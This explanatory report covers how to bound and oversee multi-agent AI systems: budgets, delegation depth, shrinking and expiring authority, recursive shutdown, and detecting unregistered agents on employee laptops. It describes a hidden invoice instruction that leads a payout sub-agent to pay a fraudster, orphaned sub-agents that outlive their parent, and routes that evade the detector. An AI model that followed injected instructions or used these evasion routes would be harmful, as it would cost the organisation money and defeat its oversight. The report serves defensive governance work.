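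The model provider can enforce a spending limit outside the agent's code, where the agent can't get round it by starting a new run. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that the company added hard monthly spending limits for organisations and projects in July 2026. Once recorded spending reaches the limit, OpenAI's servers refuse further requests. The limit covers every loop and sub-agent that uses the project's account, including loops that nobody knew about, but it doesn't cover other providers' models or paid tools.

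A monthly cap is too coarse to be the only limit. If the insurer allows 3,000 dollars a month for all its claims agents and one loop spends it all on the second day, the cap stops every claims agent until the insurer raises the cap or the month ends. The insurer could give each agent system its own project and use its own software to set a smaller budget for each claim. It could also set OpenAI's spending alerts well below the cap.

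Hou and colleagues recommend that frameworks apply a default budget to the whole repeating path, including any hand-overs, and warn developers about cycles that no limit covers. They also advise developers to cap retries and message history size separately from the number of steps.

Budgets for money or time don't prevent the harm done by repeating cheap actions. Seventy copies of the same letter to a customer cost very little to send. Actions can repeat even without a runaway loop, because when LangGraph resumes an interrupted stage, it reruns that stage from the beginning, including any actions already taken. LangChain therefore advises developers to make such actions safe to repeat, for instance by attaching a unique key to each one. The insurer's payment tool could use the claim number as the key and refuse to pay the same claim twice.

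## Limiting how far agents delegate

Step limits and budgets restrict how long agents run. When agents can start other agents, an organisation also has to limit how many a task may start and how much authority each one receives. Both limits are needed because a hundred sub-agents that can only read documents may still run up a large computing bill, and a single sub-agent with the payment tool can send money to a fraudster at almost no computing cost.

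### Depth limits and branching

A depth limit is easy to enforce. The program records each agent's level, gives each new agent a level one higher than the agent that started it, and blocks any agent that would exceed the maximum, and the model's output cannot change the count.

The depth limit caps the number of levels in the tree of agents, but not the number of children each agent can have. With three children per agent and four levels beneath the first agent, the sum introduced earlier gives 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 agents. With five children per agent, the same limit allows 781. If each agent uses 50,000 tokens, the first tree uses about 6 million and the second about 39 million, so the depth limit alone is a poor guide to total token use.

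Capping the number of children per agent can still allow a very large number of agents overall. OpenClaw allows five levels by default and five active children per agent. Each agent has its own allowance, so in principle 3,906 agents could be active at once, counting the first. An agent can also start a replacement whenever a child finishes, so the total over a whole task has no limit. The computer's capacity or the model provider's rate limits would probably stop the growth long before it reached such numbers, but the user didn't choose those limits.

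### A rule that each sub-agent must keep some work

Ehrlich and Blackman (2026) argue in *LCM* that agents can do without a depth limit. LCM, or Lossless Context Management, is a way of handling long sessions that they built into the open-source coding agent Volt. They contrast it with recursive language models, which rely on a fixed depth limit to prevent runaway execution. A fixed limit is somewhat arbitrary, since it can block a task that needs one more level and still allow a pointless chain within the limit.

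LCM limits delegation to prevent an agent from handing its entire task to a sub-agent, which hands it to another, and so on, without any agent doing the work. When a sub-agent tries to start another, it must fill in one field with the work it is handing over and another with the work it is keeping. If it can't name any work it is keeping, the program rejects the call and returns an instruction to do the work itself.

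Ehrlich and Blackman argue that delegation must end if each agent passes on strictly less work than it received. The work can't keep shrinking forever, so eventually some agent has to do what remains.

Delegation has to end if the task has a smallest unit and every hand-over removes at least one. But suppose a sub-agent receives 1,000 invoices to check, keeps one and passes on 999, the next keeps one and passes on 998, and so on. The chain ends only after 1,000 agents, even though each passed on less work than it received. So even a valid proof that delegation ends doesn't guarantee that it ends after a practical number of agents.

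Most tasks can't be counted this way. The model writes the text in both fields, and Ehrlich and Blackman don't describe an independent check of whether that text is accurate. Ordinary software can reject an empty field, but it can't determine whether one described job involves less work than another.

For example, the insurer's fraud checker might hand over "check this claim for fraud" and keep "review the result". It has named work to keep, and it may really do that work, but the next agent receives exactly the task its parent had and can hand it over in the same way. A second model could compare the descriptions, but the guarantee would then depend on that model's judgement. The rule is therefore not an effective bound, because whether it stops the chain depends on what a model outputs.

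The exemptions leave further gaps. The rule doesn't apply to the first agent, so that agent may hand over its whole task. This adds only one unnecessary level, but the rule doesn't count attempts, so the first agent could keep rejecting the answers and delegating the task again.

LCM also exempts parallel tasks, on the grounds that sub-agents working side by side don't form a chain, but each is still one level below the agent that started it. If each sub-agent can also split its task in two, ten levels of splitting produce 2,047 agents. Nothing requires the new tasks to be smaller than the original. Another of LCM's tools starts a full sub-agent for every item in a list, and those sub-agents can use the same tool again. Ehrlich and Blackman report that this hasn't recursed endlessly in their use, probably because each level works on something smaller.

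They also observed no runaway delegation in their evaluation and take this as confirmation that the rule is sufficient. The evaluation used OOLONG, a benchmark of questions about texts of up to a million tokens, on which Volt averaged 74.8 against 70.3 for Claude Code. But Volt handled the long texts with a tool that sends each item to a model in a single call, without starting any agents, so there may have been very little nested delegation to observe.

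Ehrlich and Blackman don't report how many sub-agents tried to start others, how often the program blocked them, or what happened without the rule. Even if 100 nested hand-overs produced no failures, the true failure rate could still be about 3%.

The rule is still worth having because it catches the crudest case and makes the model describe how it is dividing the work. It can stop a pointless hand-over at the second level, but that is no reason to drop the depth limit, which can stop a chain that gets past the rule.

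### Fifty sub-agents for a simple question

An agent can also start too many sub-agents at a single level of delegation. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that plans a search and starts sub-agents to look for information in parallel. Early versions started as many as 50 sub-agents for simple queries. Agents searched endlessly for sources that didn't exist and distracted each other with updates.

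A depth limit doesn't help if the lead agent starts all 50 subagents itself, because the depth is then one. LCM's rule wouldn't have helped either, because it exempts the first agent and parallel tasks.

Anthropic mainly relied on better prompts. The lead agent's instructions now match effort to the question:

- Simple fact-finding needs one agent making 3 to 10 tool calls.
- A direct comparison might need two to four sub-agents, each making 10 to 15 calls.
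- Complex research might use more than ten sub-agents with clearly divided responsibilities.

Anthropic says these guidelines help prevent excessive effort on simple queries, but gives no figures on how often the lead agent follows them. The guidelines are instructions to a model, so an organisation that wanted to enforce limits would need to build them into software. The insurer's program could, for instance, block a fifth sub-agent on any claim below 500 dollars.

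A tight cap on delegation can make results worse. On Anthropic's internal research tests, a lead agent with sub-agents outperformed a single agent by 90.2%. In a separate analysis of BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, token use explained 80% of the variation in performance. Much of the benefit of extra agents seems to come from using more tokens.

Anthropic found that single agents used about four times as many tokens as ordinary chats, and systems of several agents used about 15 times as many. It concluded that such systems make economic sense only for sufficiently valuable tasks. A difficult fraud investigation might justify the cost, but a $250 claim for spoiled food probably wouldn't.

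### Limits in current products

Developers of coding agents haven't settled on a standard limit on delegation depth. JessYT reports in *Claude Code Subagents Can Now Spawn Their Own Subagents* that Claude Code sub-agents couldn't start their own sub-agents until version 2.1.172, released on 10 June 2026, which allowed five levels. By November, Anthropic listed three levels as the default.

When a sub-agent is at the nesting limit, Claude Code normally withholds the tool for starting agents, so the sub-agent has to do the remaining work itself. This is better than ending the run with an error, which could waste the work other agents have already done. Users can change the limit, and setting it to one level turns nesting off.

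OpenAI was more cautious in its mid-2026 documentation for Codex, which allows one level of delegation by default. OpenAI advises users to keep that setting unless they specifically need sub-agents to delegate. A deeper limit can turn a broad instruction to delegate into repeated rounds of new agents, and OpenAI warns that capping the number of open threads doesn't remove the resulting cost.

Two open-source agents have similar defaults. In Nous Research's Hermes Agent, nested delegation is off until the user enables it. ZeroClaw blocks sub-agents from starting other sub-agents.

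| Product | Default levels of sub-agents | Default cap on sub-agents at once | What the cap covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 3 | 20 | The session, with exceptions |
| Codex | 1 | 6 open threads | All open agent threads |
| OpenClaw | 5 | 5 active children | Each agent separately |
| Hermes Agent | 1 | 10 parallel tasks | Each batch of tasks |

A cap on how many agents can run at once limits the rate of spending, but not the total. If Claude Code keeps 20 sub-agents running and each takes five minutes, a session can run 240 an hour.

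A shared token budget limits total delegation directly, so the shape of the delegation tree matters much less. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI v0.142 Delegation Modes and Token Budgets*, describes a Codex setting that gives all of a session's sub-agents a single token allowance, set at 100,000 in the example configuration. If every sub-agent must read 5,000 tokens of instructions before starting work, 100,000 tokens are enough for at most 20 sub-agents, whether they are side by side or in a chain.

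The budget counts cached input in full, even though cached input costs 90% less, so the budget limits the volume of text more accurately than the bill. It can also end a task before the work is finished. In one of Vaughan's examples, the parent gets a warning that 5,000 tokens remain, starts a final sub-task anyway, and Codex aborts the turn when the tokens run out. The insurer could reserve part of the budget for the orchestrator so it can at least report which checks are unfinished.

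### Authority that shrinks and expires

Limiting the number of agents doesn't limit what each one may do. The usual principle is that authority should shrink at each hand-over, which security specialists call attenuation. If $A_k$ is the set of actions allowed to the agent at level $k$, then

$$A_{k+1} \subseteq A_k.$$

Suppose a claims officer can read every claim file and approve payments of up to $5,000. The officer lets the orchestrator read one claim file and approve payments of up to $500, both until five o'clock. The orchestrator lets the payout sub-agent make one payment of up to $250 on that claim. If the sub-agent starts a helper to read an invoice, the helper gets the invoice but no payment tool.

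The formula also allows the two sets to be equal, so a sub-agent that inherits all its parent's permissions satisfies it. Hermes Agent works roughly this way. Its sub-agents receive the parent's tools, except for a few such as those for memory and sending messages, and can't request others. ZeroClaw won't start a sub-agent whose settings would give it more authority than its parent. These rules stop authority from growing, but someone still has to decide which permissions each sub-agent doesn't need.

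Authority can also spread from a sub-agent to the main agent. When a background sub-agent in Claude Code asks for permission and the user approves the action for the rest of the session, the approval also applies to the main conversation. A user who meant to trust one sub-agent with one kind of action has trusted all of them with it. In Codex, a developer can define a reviewer sub-agent as read-only, but permission changes the user makes during the session override such defaults when a new sub-agent starts.

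Putting an expiry time on each grant of authority limits how long a mistake lasts. A sub-agent's grant shouldn't outlast the grants above it, so its effective expiry time is the earliest in the chain.

If the orchestrator's authority ends at five o'clock, a payout grant marked "valid until midnight" should stop working at five too. This requires the payment tool to check the whole chain of grants when the payment happens, not just the last one.

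OpenClaw fixes some of a sub-agent's permissions when it starts and rechecks others as it runs. The sub-agent gets a copy of the requester's tool rules and normally keeps it even if the owner later changes those rules, though current global and sandbox restrictions still apply. For memory access, OpenClaw rechecks every parent in the chain, and resetting or removing one cuts off access at the next protected operation. An owner who wants to withdraw a tool immediately therefore has to know which kind of rule controls it.

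Another gap is that OpenClaw always gives sub-agents access to shared login profiles as a fallback, and it has no setting to stop an agent from using them. Removing a tool may block one way of reaching an account, but giving each agent a separate login would be a stronger control.

### Checking the whole chain

*Overlaying Governance*, by Ibrahim and Li (2026) of Huawei, describes a system that makes these checks at every request. It adds agents to an organisation's existing access rules without changing what people may do. The system stores permissions as links between people, agents and resources. A link from a person to an agent means the agent may act for that person, and the link can carry conditions, such as an expiry time.

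When the payout sub-agent asks to read a claim file, the system:

1. finds the people who may read the file;
2. follows the delegation links from those people, ignoring any link whose conditions don't hold at that moment, and collects every agent it reaches;
3. finds the agents with a live session in the file's scope, such as the claims department, or in a wider scope that contains it;
4. allows the request only if the payout sub-agent is in both groups of agents.

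Ibrahim and Li prove that whenever these rules allow an agent to do something, a valid chain leading to that agent starts with a person who has that permission. If the claims officer withdraws the orchestrator's authority, every agent below the orchestrator loses access at its next check, unless another valid chain leads to that agent.

The proof covers the rules, not the whole deployment. It assumes that the stored links are genuine, and the protection works only if every action goes through the check. For example, an agent that has found a database password in a file can bypass the system.

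The proof also does not establish that authority shrinks as it is delegated. In the basic rules, a delegation link lets one agent act for another party without specifying which actions it may take, such as reading files or making payments. If the claims officer may do both, and the files and the payment system are in the same scope, a fraud checker with a live session in that scope could qualify to do both. To prevent this, the insurer has to add a condition to the link or put payments in a separate scope. Ibrahim and Li acknowledge that what counts as a narrower scope depends on the organisation.

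They tested how fast the checks run, using artificial data modelled on Google Drive and Slack. In the largest Drive test, with 1,000 users, 500 agents and about 786,000 stored links, the median check took 6.8 milliseconds, compared with 5.3 without the agents. The mean more than doubled, so some checks were much slower than the median. Since a call to a language model often takes seconds, checking every action seems to add little delay.

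The tests provide less evidence about long chains, because each chain tested had one link from a person to an agent and at most two more between agents. That would cover the claims officer, the orchestrator, the payout sub-agent and one helper, but not a chain at OpenClaw's default depth. The tests didn't use a language model, so the results don't show whether the system would restrain an agent following hostile instructions.

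### The confused deputy

Suppose the fraud checker can read invoices but can't make payments. It reads an invoice containing a hidden instruction and asks the payout sub-agent to send 250 dollars to a new account. The payout sub-agent is allowed to make payments, so the payment tool accepts its credential and sends the money.

A confused deputy is an agent that uses its own authority to carry out a request the sender wasn't entitled to make. The problem long predates language models, but Reid and colleagues consider agents especially prone to it because models generally don't check whether the source of an instruction has the authority to give it. In a related version, an agent that lacks a permission starts a new agent that has it.

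Checking the delegation chain doesn't necessarily help. Ibrahim and Li give the example of a document reader that encounters an instruction to push code to production but can't follow it because it has no access to the code repository. They add that this protection holds only if nobody has separately given a coding agent that access. If the coding agent has a valid grant and accepts the reader's request, the check finds a proper chain and allows the action. The same would happen with the insurer's payout sub-agent.

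One solution is to allow only actions that both the requester and the deputy could perform. This would block the fraud checker's request, but it would also prevent an orchestrator without payment rights from asking the payout sub-agent to make a legitimate payment. The insurer would have to give the orchestrator payment rights as well, which would make its errors more dangerous.

Attaching the authority to a particular payment would be safer. When the claims officer approves claim 1042, the software could create a grant for one payment of 250 dollars to the customer's existing account. The payment tool would check the claim number, amount and account against this grant, whichever agent made the request, so it would reject a payment to the fraud checker's new account. Reid and colleagues similarly recommend checking at each privileged action that the person in charge has authorized the request,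 especially after a hand-over, delay or retry.

A draft on the website of the IETF, a body that develops internet standards, proposes a suitable record. Before an agent starts, the user signs a receipt that states the scope, limits and time window of the agent's authority, and the system adds it to an append-only log. The log shows what the user authorised, but the payment tool still has to compare each payment with the receipt.

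A sub-agent's report can also confuse its parent. Claude Code adds a header to returned reports stating that any instructions or claims of approval in them don't carry the user's authority. It also marks some text that imitates system messages, but it doesn't remove anything or judge whether the content is malicious. The parent model may therefore still follow an instruction in a report. Anthropic recognises this risk and tells developers to restrict what sub-agents can reach. AgentSys, described earlier, goes further by keeping raw outside text away from the parent.

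### Sub-agents that outlast their parent

An orphaned sub-agent is one that keeps running after the agent that started it has stopped. If the claims officer notices an error and stops the orchestrator, an orphaned payout sub-agent might still make the payment.

It is fine for a sub-agent to keep running after the agent that started it has finished, as long as something still receives its result and can stop it. In some Claude Code configurations, for example, a sub-agent can start another in the background and finish first, and the remaining agent then reports to the main conversation.

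Reid and colleagues recommend recursive shutdown, in which stopping an orchestrator also stops its sub-agents and everything below them. OpenClaw does this when a user explicitly cancels an orchestrator. Resetting a conversation also cancels its unfinished sub-agents. If some can't be cancelled, OpenClaw reports the failure before it clears the conversation. Otherwise, a user could see the empty conversation and assume that all the work had stopped.

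If the program stops the agents it knows about while one of them is starting another, the new agent can keep running. The program should therefore block all new starts before stopping every agent on its list. It should also keep that list outside the orchestrator, because an orchestrator that crashes can't pass on a shutdown signal.

A fixed time limit ends an agent's run even if the signal never arrives. OpenClaw lets users set a time limit for sub-agents. Its sample configuration uses 900 seconds, but a value of zero means no limit. Codex limits each worker in an experimental batch feature to 1,800 seconds by default, but this limit doesn't apply to its ordinary sub-agents.

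Sub-agents' running times can add up along a chain of delegation. Suppose each sub-agent may run for 15 minutes and starts a new one a level down just before its time runs out. With five levels, the work can continue for about 75 minutes, and without a depth limit it can continue indefinitely. Giving every sub-agent the same deadline as its parent, or an earlier one, keeps the whole chain within the first sub-agent's 15 minutes.

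Reid and colleagues also suggest platform-wide caps on the number of sub-agents, their request rate and their resource use. These caps limit the damage from orphaned sub-agents but don't remove them. Orphans may also block legitimate work. If five of them count toward a cap of 20, only 15 places remain for other sub-agents.

Withdrawing authority is a useful backup to shutdown. Under Ibrahim and Li's rules, removing the orchestrator's delegation would block the payout sub-agent's next payment even if the sub-agent were still running, provided it had no other valid chain of delegation. The sub-agent could still use tokens, and any payment already sent would stand. The insurer can test both controls in a copy of the system by stopping the orchestrator halfway through an invented claim, once with the normal command and once by crashing it. The insurer can then count the agents still running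 and check whether any can make a payment.

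## Finding unregistered agents on company computers

Step limits and delegation rules only help with agents an organisation knows about. Suppose one of the insurer's claims handlers writes a 40-line Python script that sends customers' letters to a language model and runs the commands in the model's output. The script runs on the handler's laptop under the handler's login. It isn't in the insurer's inventory, and nobody has given it a budget or decided what it may store.

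In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) describe Agent Detector, an open-source program they built to find unregistered agents on Windows computers. They designed it mainly to find agents run by employees who want to work faster and aren't hiding anything. A determined user with administrator rights can defeat it, for example by running the agent in a virtual machine.

### Why software inventories miss agents

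Security products already list the software on company computers by looking for the traces that installers leave behind. The handler's script has no installer, so an inventory shows only that the laptop has Python. Many colleagues who have never used an agent also have Python on their laptops.

Canale and Soulis compared the traces of two agents on the same computer. Claude Code left an editor extension, an installed package, configuration folders and a dated history folder, as well as its running process and its connection to Anthropic. A short Python agent left only a connection to Anthropic and a shell (the program in which it ran commands), and both last only as long as the script runs.

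Network monitoring doesn't reliably find the agents that other methods miss. Model providers encrypt their traffic, and many use content-delivery networks, whose servers also carry unrelated websites. A monitor can often record that a laptop contacted a provider, but not which program did so. If the insurer has approved a program that uses OpenAI's models, the monitor can't tell its traffic from that of the handler's script. Other scripts reach models through a relay whose address has no obvious link to AI, or run on laptops outside the company network. A model running on the laptop itself sends no outside traffic.

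Some security products now look for agents specifically. A preview feature in Microsoft's Defender security software recognises more than 20 named agents on Windows, including Claude Code and OpenClaw. It would not recognise the handler's script, which is not a named agent. The feature also counts each combination of user, device and agent type once, so Claude Code running in 15 project folders appears as one agent. That is enough to show who uses Claude Code, but an inventory that records a purpose for each agent might need 15 entries.

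### Behavioural twins

If an agent has no recognisable name, a detector could look at the agent's behaviour instead. A typical agent keeps a connection to a remote service and runs commands between replies, but so does a lot of ordinary software. For instance, the standard command for installing JavaScript packages downloads files over an encrypted connection and runs installation scripts in a shell.

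Canale and Soulis describe a running program $p$ by two sets of features:

$$x(p) = (\beta(p), \iota(p)).$$

Here $\beta$ is behaviour, such as which processes the program starts and when it opens connections. The other part, $\iota$, is identity, meaning the names and addresses of the software and of the services it contacts. Programs $a$ and $b$ are behavioural twins if $\beta(a) = \beta(b)$ but $\iota(a) \neq \iota(b)$. A detector $f$ that uses only behaviour has to treat them alike:

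$$f(a) = f(b).$$

If $a$ is an agent and $b$ isn't, the detector either misses the agent or raises a false alarm.

Suppose the handler's script contacts a model every five seconds and runs a command after each reply, and a colleague's script does the same with a weather service. Both scripts produce the same pattern of processes and connections, but the insurer wants to know about the first and has no reason to interrupt the second.

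Canale and Soulis acknowledge that the proof is trivial. Its practical importance depends on how often real programs come close to being twins. Real agents may differ from other software in ways a better detector could use. For example, models usually stream their answers in small pieces, and an agent's next command tends to follow the end of the stream. Canale and Soulis tested only simple rules based on processes and connections, so their results don't rule out behavioural detection in general.

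### How Agent Detector works

Agent Detector combines behaviour with the identity of the remote service. In normal use, a scheduled task runs it every hour with full system rights:

1. It reads the running programs, their network connections, the installed tools and their settings, and Windows' own traces of recently run programs. It sends nothing over the network.
2. It compares the connections with a catalogue of 184 entries for AI services. It ignores browsers, since the company's web controls already cover chatbots on websites.
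3. If a program is connected to a model, it checks whether that program has started a shell or another program that can run code. If so, it reports a probable agent.
4. It adds any other evidence, such as settings that belong to one of 39 known tools, or a program using a network port typical of local models.
5. It groups the evidence by tool and user, and rates its confidence as high, medium or low.

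The second step is difficult because Windows lists a connection's numeric address but not the name of the service. Anthropic publishes a range of addresses reserved for its models, so a connection to that range is good evidence by itself that the computer is contacting them. For providers on shared networks, Agent Detector relies on the DNS cache, a temporary record of the names the computer has recently looked up and the addresses it received.

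The organisation also supplies a list of approved tools and services, and the detector marks a finding as approved if either is on the list. If the insurer approves Anthropic's service for its official claims agents, the detector may also mark the handler's script as approved, because the script contacts the same service. The insurer would still have to compare the findings with its agent inventory to identify unregistered agents.

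### Testing it on one workstation

Canale and Soulis wrote 12 synthetic agents in three programming languages. The agents contacted real services, mostly model providers, but used an invalid key, so they received no model responses. Most also ran harmless commands in a shell. Nearly all kept their connections and shells open throughout, which made them easy to find.

The researchers added three AI components that weren't agents, such as a program that called a model but had no tools. They also included nine harmless workloads: three close counterparts of the agents, five ordinary programming jobs, and a script that had caused a false alarm in an earlier version. They ran everything five times on one laptop.

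Two behaviour-only rules serve as a comparison. The interpreter rule flags a program such as Python if it has an encrypted web connection and has started a shell. The any-process rule applies the same test to every program. The table counts what each method flagged in at least three of the five runs.

| | Interpreter rule | Any-process rule | Agent Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents found, out of 12 | 9 | 10 | 12 |
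| AI components found, out of 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Twins wrongly flagged, out of 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Other harmless workloads wrongly flagged, out of 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Both rules also flagged the JavaScript installation and missed an agent using a local model. Outside the planned workloads, the any-process rule flagged a code editor and Windows Explorer, the file manager. A fourth method recognised agents only by the file names of known products and found none of the 12.

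Agent Detector found two of the agents in only three of five runs. One used OpenAI's service, and the other was intermittent, closing its connection between calls. When the researchers repeated the test with administrator rights, the detector found the OpenAI agent every time but never found the intermittent one. It missed the intermittent agent because the scans and the agent's calls both followed regular schedules, so the scans kept falling at nearly the same point in the agent's cycle. The change in rights played no part.

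Three further tests defeated the detector completely:

- An agent contacted its model through a relay that was missing from the catalogue and not declared in any setting.
- A script finished after five seconds, before the scan began.
- An agent ran inside Windows' built-in Linux environment, which keeps its processes and connections out of the tables that the detector reads.

### What an hourly scan would catch

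In the main test, each scan came within about half a minute of an agent starting. An hourly scan will usually arrive much later.

To measure the effect, Canale and Soulis scanned the intermittent agent 40 times at random intervals. The detector reported it 15 times, or 38%. If the insurer's scans each had that chance independently, and one scan a day fell while the handler was using such an agent, the chance of finding it within five days would be

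$$1 - (1 - 0.375)^5 \approx 0.90.$$

That may be good enough for an inventory, but not for preventing damage on the first day. This agent also used Anthropic's reserved addresses. If it had used a shared network's addresses instead, the detector would have needed to catch a connection and a shell at the same moment, which happened in four of the 40 scans. At that rate, the chance of detecting the agent within five days is about 41%.

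Agents that hold a single connection open for a long time cause a different problem, because they look up the provider's name only once and the DNS cache soon drops it. For the four providers on shared networks, the detector could no longer identify the connections after one to five minutes, although the agents stayed connected. If an agent holds one connection for an hour and the name stays in the cache for five minutes, an hourly scan has about a one in 12 chance of identifying it, unless another program looks up the same name.

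Scripts that run only briefly are even harder to detect. If a script runs for five seconds once a day, hourly scans have roughly a one in 720 chance of catching it on a given day.

Scanning more often would take little time, since a scan took 154 milliseconds, but even a scan every minute would miss most five-second scripts. Continuous logging could catch them by recording each name lookup and each new process as it happens. Some companies already collect such logs. Help Net Security's *OpenClaw Scanner* describes a free tool from the security company Astrix that searches existing logs for OpenClaw without running anything on employees' computers. The tool looks only for OpenClaw, so finding home-made scripts would require a more general search.

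### How much so small a test can show

The test is good evidence that the two behaviour-only rules can't separate agents from ordinary programs that behave the same way. One clear example of such a program is enough to show this basic flaw, and testing a thousand laptops wouldn't change that.

This result is weak evidence about how often Agent Detector would succeed in a real company. Even if the agents and harmless workloads had been random samples, finding all 12 agents would be consistent with a true detection rate as low as 74%, and raising no false alarms on the nine harmless workloads would be consistent with a false alarm rate as high as about one in three. The researchers also picked the workloads themselves. Five of the 21 agents and harmless workloads had exposed faults in the detector that the researchers then fixed, so success on those five shows only that the fixes worked.

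The share of correct alerts also depends heavily on the mix of programs in the test. The interpreter rule raised 13 alerts, nine of them correct (69%). With 30 twins in the test instead of three, the same rule would have raised 40 alerts, with only nine correct (about 23%).

Canale and Soulis acknowledge much of this and propose a field study of several weeks on real employees' computers. Until someone runs one, the insurer should treat a finding as a reason to check the laptop, and shouldn't treat a clean scan as proof that a laptop has no agents.

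### When tools multiply faster than anyone retires them

Canale and Soulis think agents could make the amount of unapproved software grow much faster, because agents can write scripts, set up automations and install other tools. Some of these programs call a model themselves and could create more without human involvement.

Their model follows the stock of unapproved tools, $X_t$, from one month $t$ to the next:

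$$X_{t+1} = (1 - \delta + \sigma\phi)X_t + \rho A_t.$$

$A_t$ is the number of employees using unapproved agents, and each employee creates $\rho$ tools a month. A fraction $\phi$ of the existing tools are agentic, and each of those creates $\sigma$ more a month. The organisation loses a share $\delta$ of its tools each month because it retires them or their owners abandon them.

Take an insurer with 1,000 employees, all using unapproved agents, and 2,000 unapproved tools. In the researchers' own illustration, $\rho = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.05$, and their results imply $\sigma\phi = 0.10$. This could mean that a fifth of the tools are agentic and each creates one new tool every two months. In the next month, employees create 500 tools, existing tools create 200, and 100 disappear:

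$$X_{t+1} = 0.95 \times 2{,}000 + 0.10 \times 2{,}000 + 0.5 \times 1{,}000 = 2{,}600.$$

Because $\sigma\phi$ is larger than $\delta$, the stock would keep growing even if employees stopped creating tools. It would then grow by 5% a month and double in a little over 14 months.

If the insurer raises $\delta$ to 0.15, growth eventually stops. With $N$ employees all using agents, the stock settles at

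$$\frac{\rho N}{\delta - \sigma\phi} = \frac{0.5 \times 1{,}000}{0.15 - 0.10} = 10{,}000.$$

That is still ten tools per employee, ten times the level in the researchers' example without agents. Detection and retirement alone wouldn't bring the number back down, so the insurer would also have to offer approved alternatives, restrict what agents can install, or limit automations that call a model.

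These numbers only illustrate the model. Canale and Soulis know of no measurement of $\sigma$, and they don't argue that any organisation has crossed the threshold. Money and the number of tools people find useful would also limit real growth.

The model may overestimate how many tools the organisation can retire, because it uses a fixed monthly share however many tools there are. At 10,000 tools, 15% is 1,500 a month. If a small IT team has to find and remove most of those, it may not keep up.

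Agent Detector also wouldn't find every tool in the stock. A script written by an agent may never contact a model, in which case it leaves none of the evidence the detector looks for. But such scripts don't create further tools. Finding the agentic tools matters more for stopping the runaway growth, because removing them lowers $\phi$ as well as the total.

### What Snyk measured

Canale and Soulis take their figures on developers' machines from Snyk, which sells software for securing code and AI tools. According to Snyk's *What nearly 10,000 developer environments reveal about agentic development risk* (2026), 43% of developers ran at least two AI coding environments, and 50.8% had at least one MCP server, a program that connects agents to tools or data through a standard called the Model Context Protocol.

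Snyk's *Inside the Agentic Development Supply Chain* (2026), the page introducing the full report, adds that 37% ran three or more coding environments. Together, the developers had 4,524 different MCP server configurations, so a short list of approved servers would probably miss many of those in use.

The figures come from data collected on the machines, which is better than asking developers to remember what they installed. But Snyk counted installed tools whether or not an employer had approved them. The sample includes early users of a new Snyk product, who may have adopted AI tools sooner than other companies. Snyk (2026) announced that product, which finds and controls these tools, on the day it published the figures.

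Canale and Soulis also report that Snyk found MCP servers outside companies' central inventories, but Snyk's article says only that servers "may be installed" outside them.

Canale and Soulis also cite Snyk for the statement that security teams see roughly a third of their organisation's real AI footprint, but this figure needs even more care. The source is Snyk's *Enterprises Are Blind to Two-Thirds of Their Own AI Attack Surface* (2026), which draws on scans of about 1.39 million code repositories. Snyk counted models, agent frameworks, MCP servers, datasets and other components, and found about three times as many components in total as models. Virtualization Review's *Snyk Finds Agentic AI Stacks Outgrowing Model Inventories* (2026) describes the same comparison.

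So the "third" is what a team would see if its inventory listed only models. It doesn't mean that two-thirds of agents are unregistered, because Snyk's description of its method mentions no comparison with the inventories that security teams actually keep, and the data come from code repositories rather than laptops. Snyk again has a commercial interest, since the announcement presents its own platform as the way to close the gap.

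### Telling the user or blocking the agent

Agent Detector warns users but doesn't stop any agents. If it finds an unapproved tool with medium or high confidence, it opens a window that lists the tool and links to the company's AI policy. The user has to tick a box to close the window, and the program logs this. The notice returns at every scan until the agent is gone.

Canale and Soulis argue that blocking can push people towards personal devices, where the company sees even less. They also think many employees don't know the policy. A model in *Governing Bring Your Own AI* (Bello and Hastings, 2026) offers some support. In it, prohibition leaves nearly as much risk as the baseline, while several layers of controls reduce risk substantially. However, the result depends on the values Bello and Hastings chose, and they modelled personal accounts on services such as ChatGPT rather than agents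 on laptops.

The notice doesn't enforce anything, so the claims handler can tick the box and carry on. After a week of hourly notices, the handler may no longer read them. Canale and Soulis didn't test whether notices change what employees do. The log entry is weak evidence that anyone read the text, because any program running under the user's account, in principle including the agent, can write one.

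Many organisations already depend on employees' cooperation for AI security. In Cybersecurity Insiders' *2026 AI Risk and Readiness Report* (2026), a survey published by the security vendor Netskope, 31% relied mainly on written policies and employee compliance to enforce it, while only 23% enforced it at the point of action. A notice makes a written policy harder to overlook, but the organisation still relies on people to follow it.

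Blocking also has practical limits. In May, Microsoft (2026) announced that companies would be able to find and block agents on Windows computers, starting with OpenClaw. According to Microsoft's instructions for the preview, the block covers common ways of running OpenClaw and can take from 15 minutes to eight hours to reach a computer. An employee could do a lot with an agent in that time, and the block doesn't cover home-made scripts.

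A false alarm also does more harm if the software blocks what it finds. An unnecessary notice wastes a few seconds, but blocking could stop a legitimate program in the middle of its work. The insurer could send notices for most findings and block only known products it has banned. For customers' medical details and payments, it could accept connections only from approved programs with their own credentials, so the script couldn't connect using only the handler's login.

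### Privacy limits on scanning

Agent Detector monitors employees' computers, so the insurer has to protect employees' privacy as well as its own data. The program doesn't read prompts, conversations or the contents of files. It records that an access key exists but not its value, and keeps only the host name from a model service's web address. To find some settings, it does briefly read the memory of running programs, which may contain secrets, and filters out what it doesn't need.

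Even these limited records can gradually form a timeline of when a person works with an agent, because they include an hourly entry for each user. Leaving out the user's name doesn't make a report anonymous if only one person uses the laptop. The insurer therefore needs to decide who may search the records and when to delete them. It might keep individual findings only until someone has registered or removed the agent, and keep totals after that.

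Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a private employer would typically rely on its legitimate interest in keeping its systems secure. Consent is a poor legal basis because employees can rarely refuse their employer freely. An employee who ticks the box on the notice confirms receiving the information but does not agree to monitoring. Canale and Soulis also advise organisations to assume that an hourly scan of every laptop requires a formal assessment of its effects on privacy.

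*Protégez les données de vos collaborateurs*, guidance from the French data protection authority (CNIL), adds that employers must not keep staff under permanent surveillance, which makes the detector's technical gaps harder to fix. Continuous logging would catch more short-lived agents than an hourly scan, but it would also record much more of what employees do, and the insurer would have to show that a less intrusive method wouldn't be enough.

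Scanning without telling anyone raises further problems. Microsoft says discovery in Defender starts automatically on computers that meet its requirements, and Canale and Soulis quote Microsoft guidance that users aren't notified. Agent Detector also has a silent mode, so that a company can count false alarms in a pilot before it interrupts people with notices. In France, an employer would still have to tell staff about the monitoring before a silent pilot began and, if it had 50 or more employees, consult the works council.

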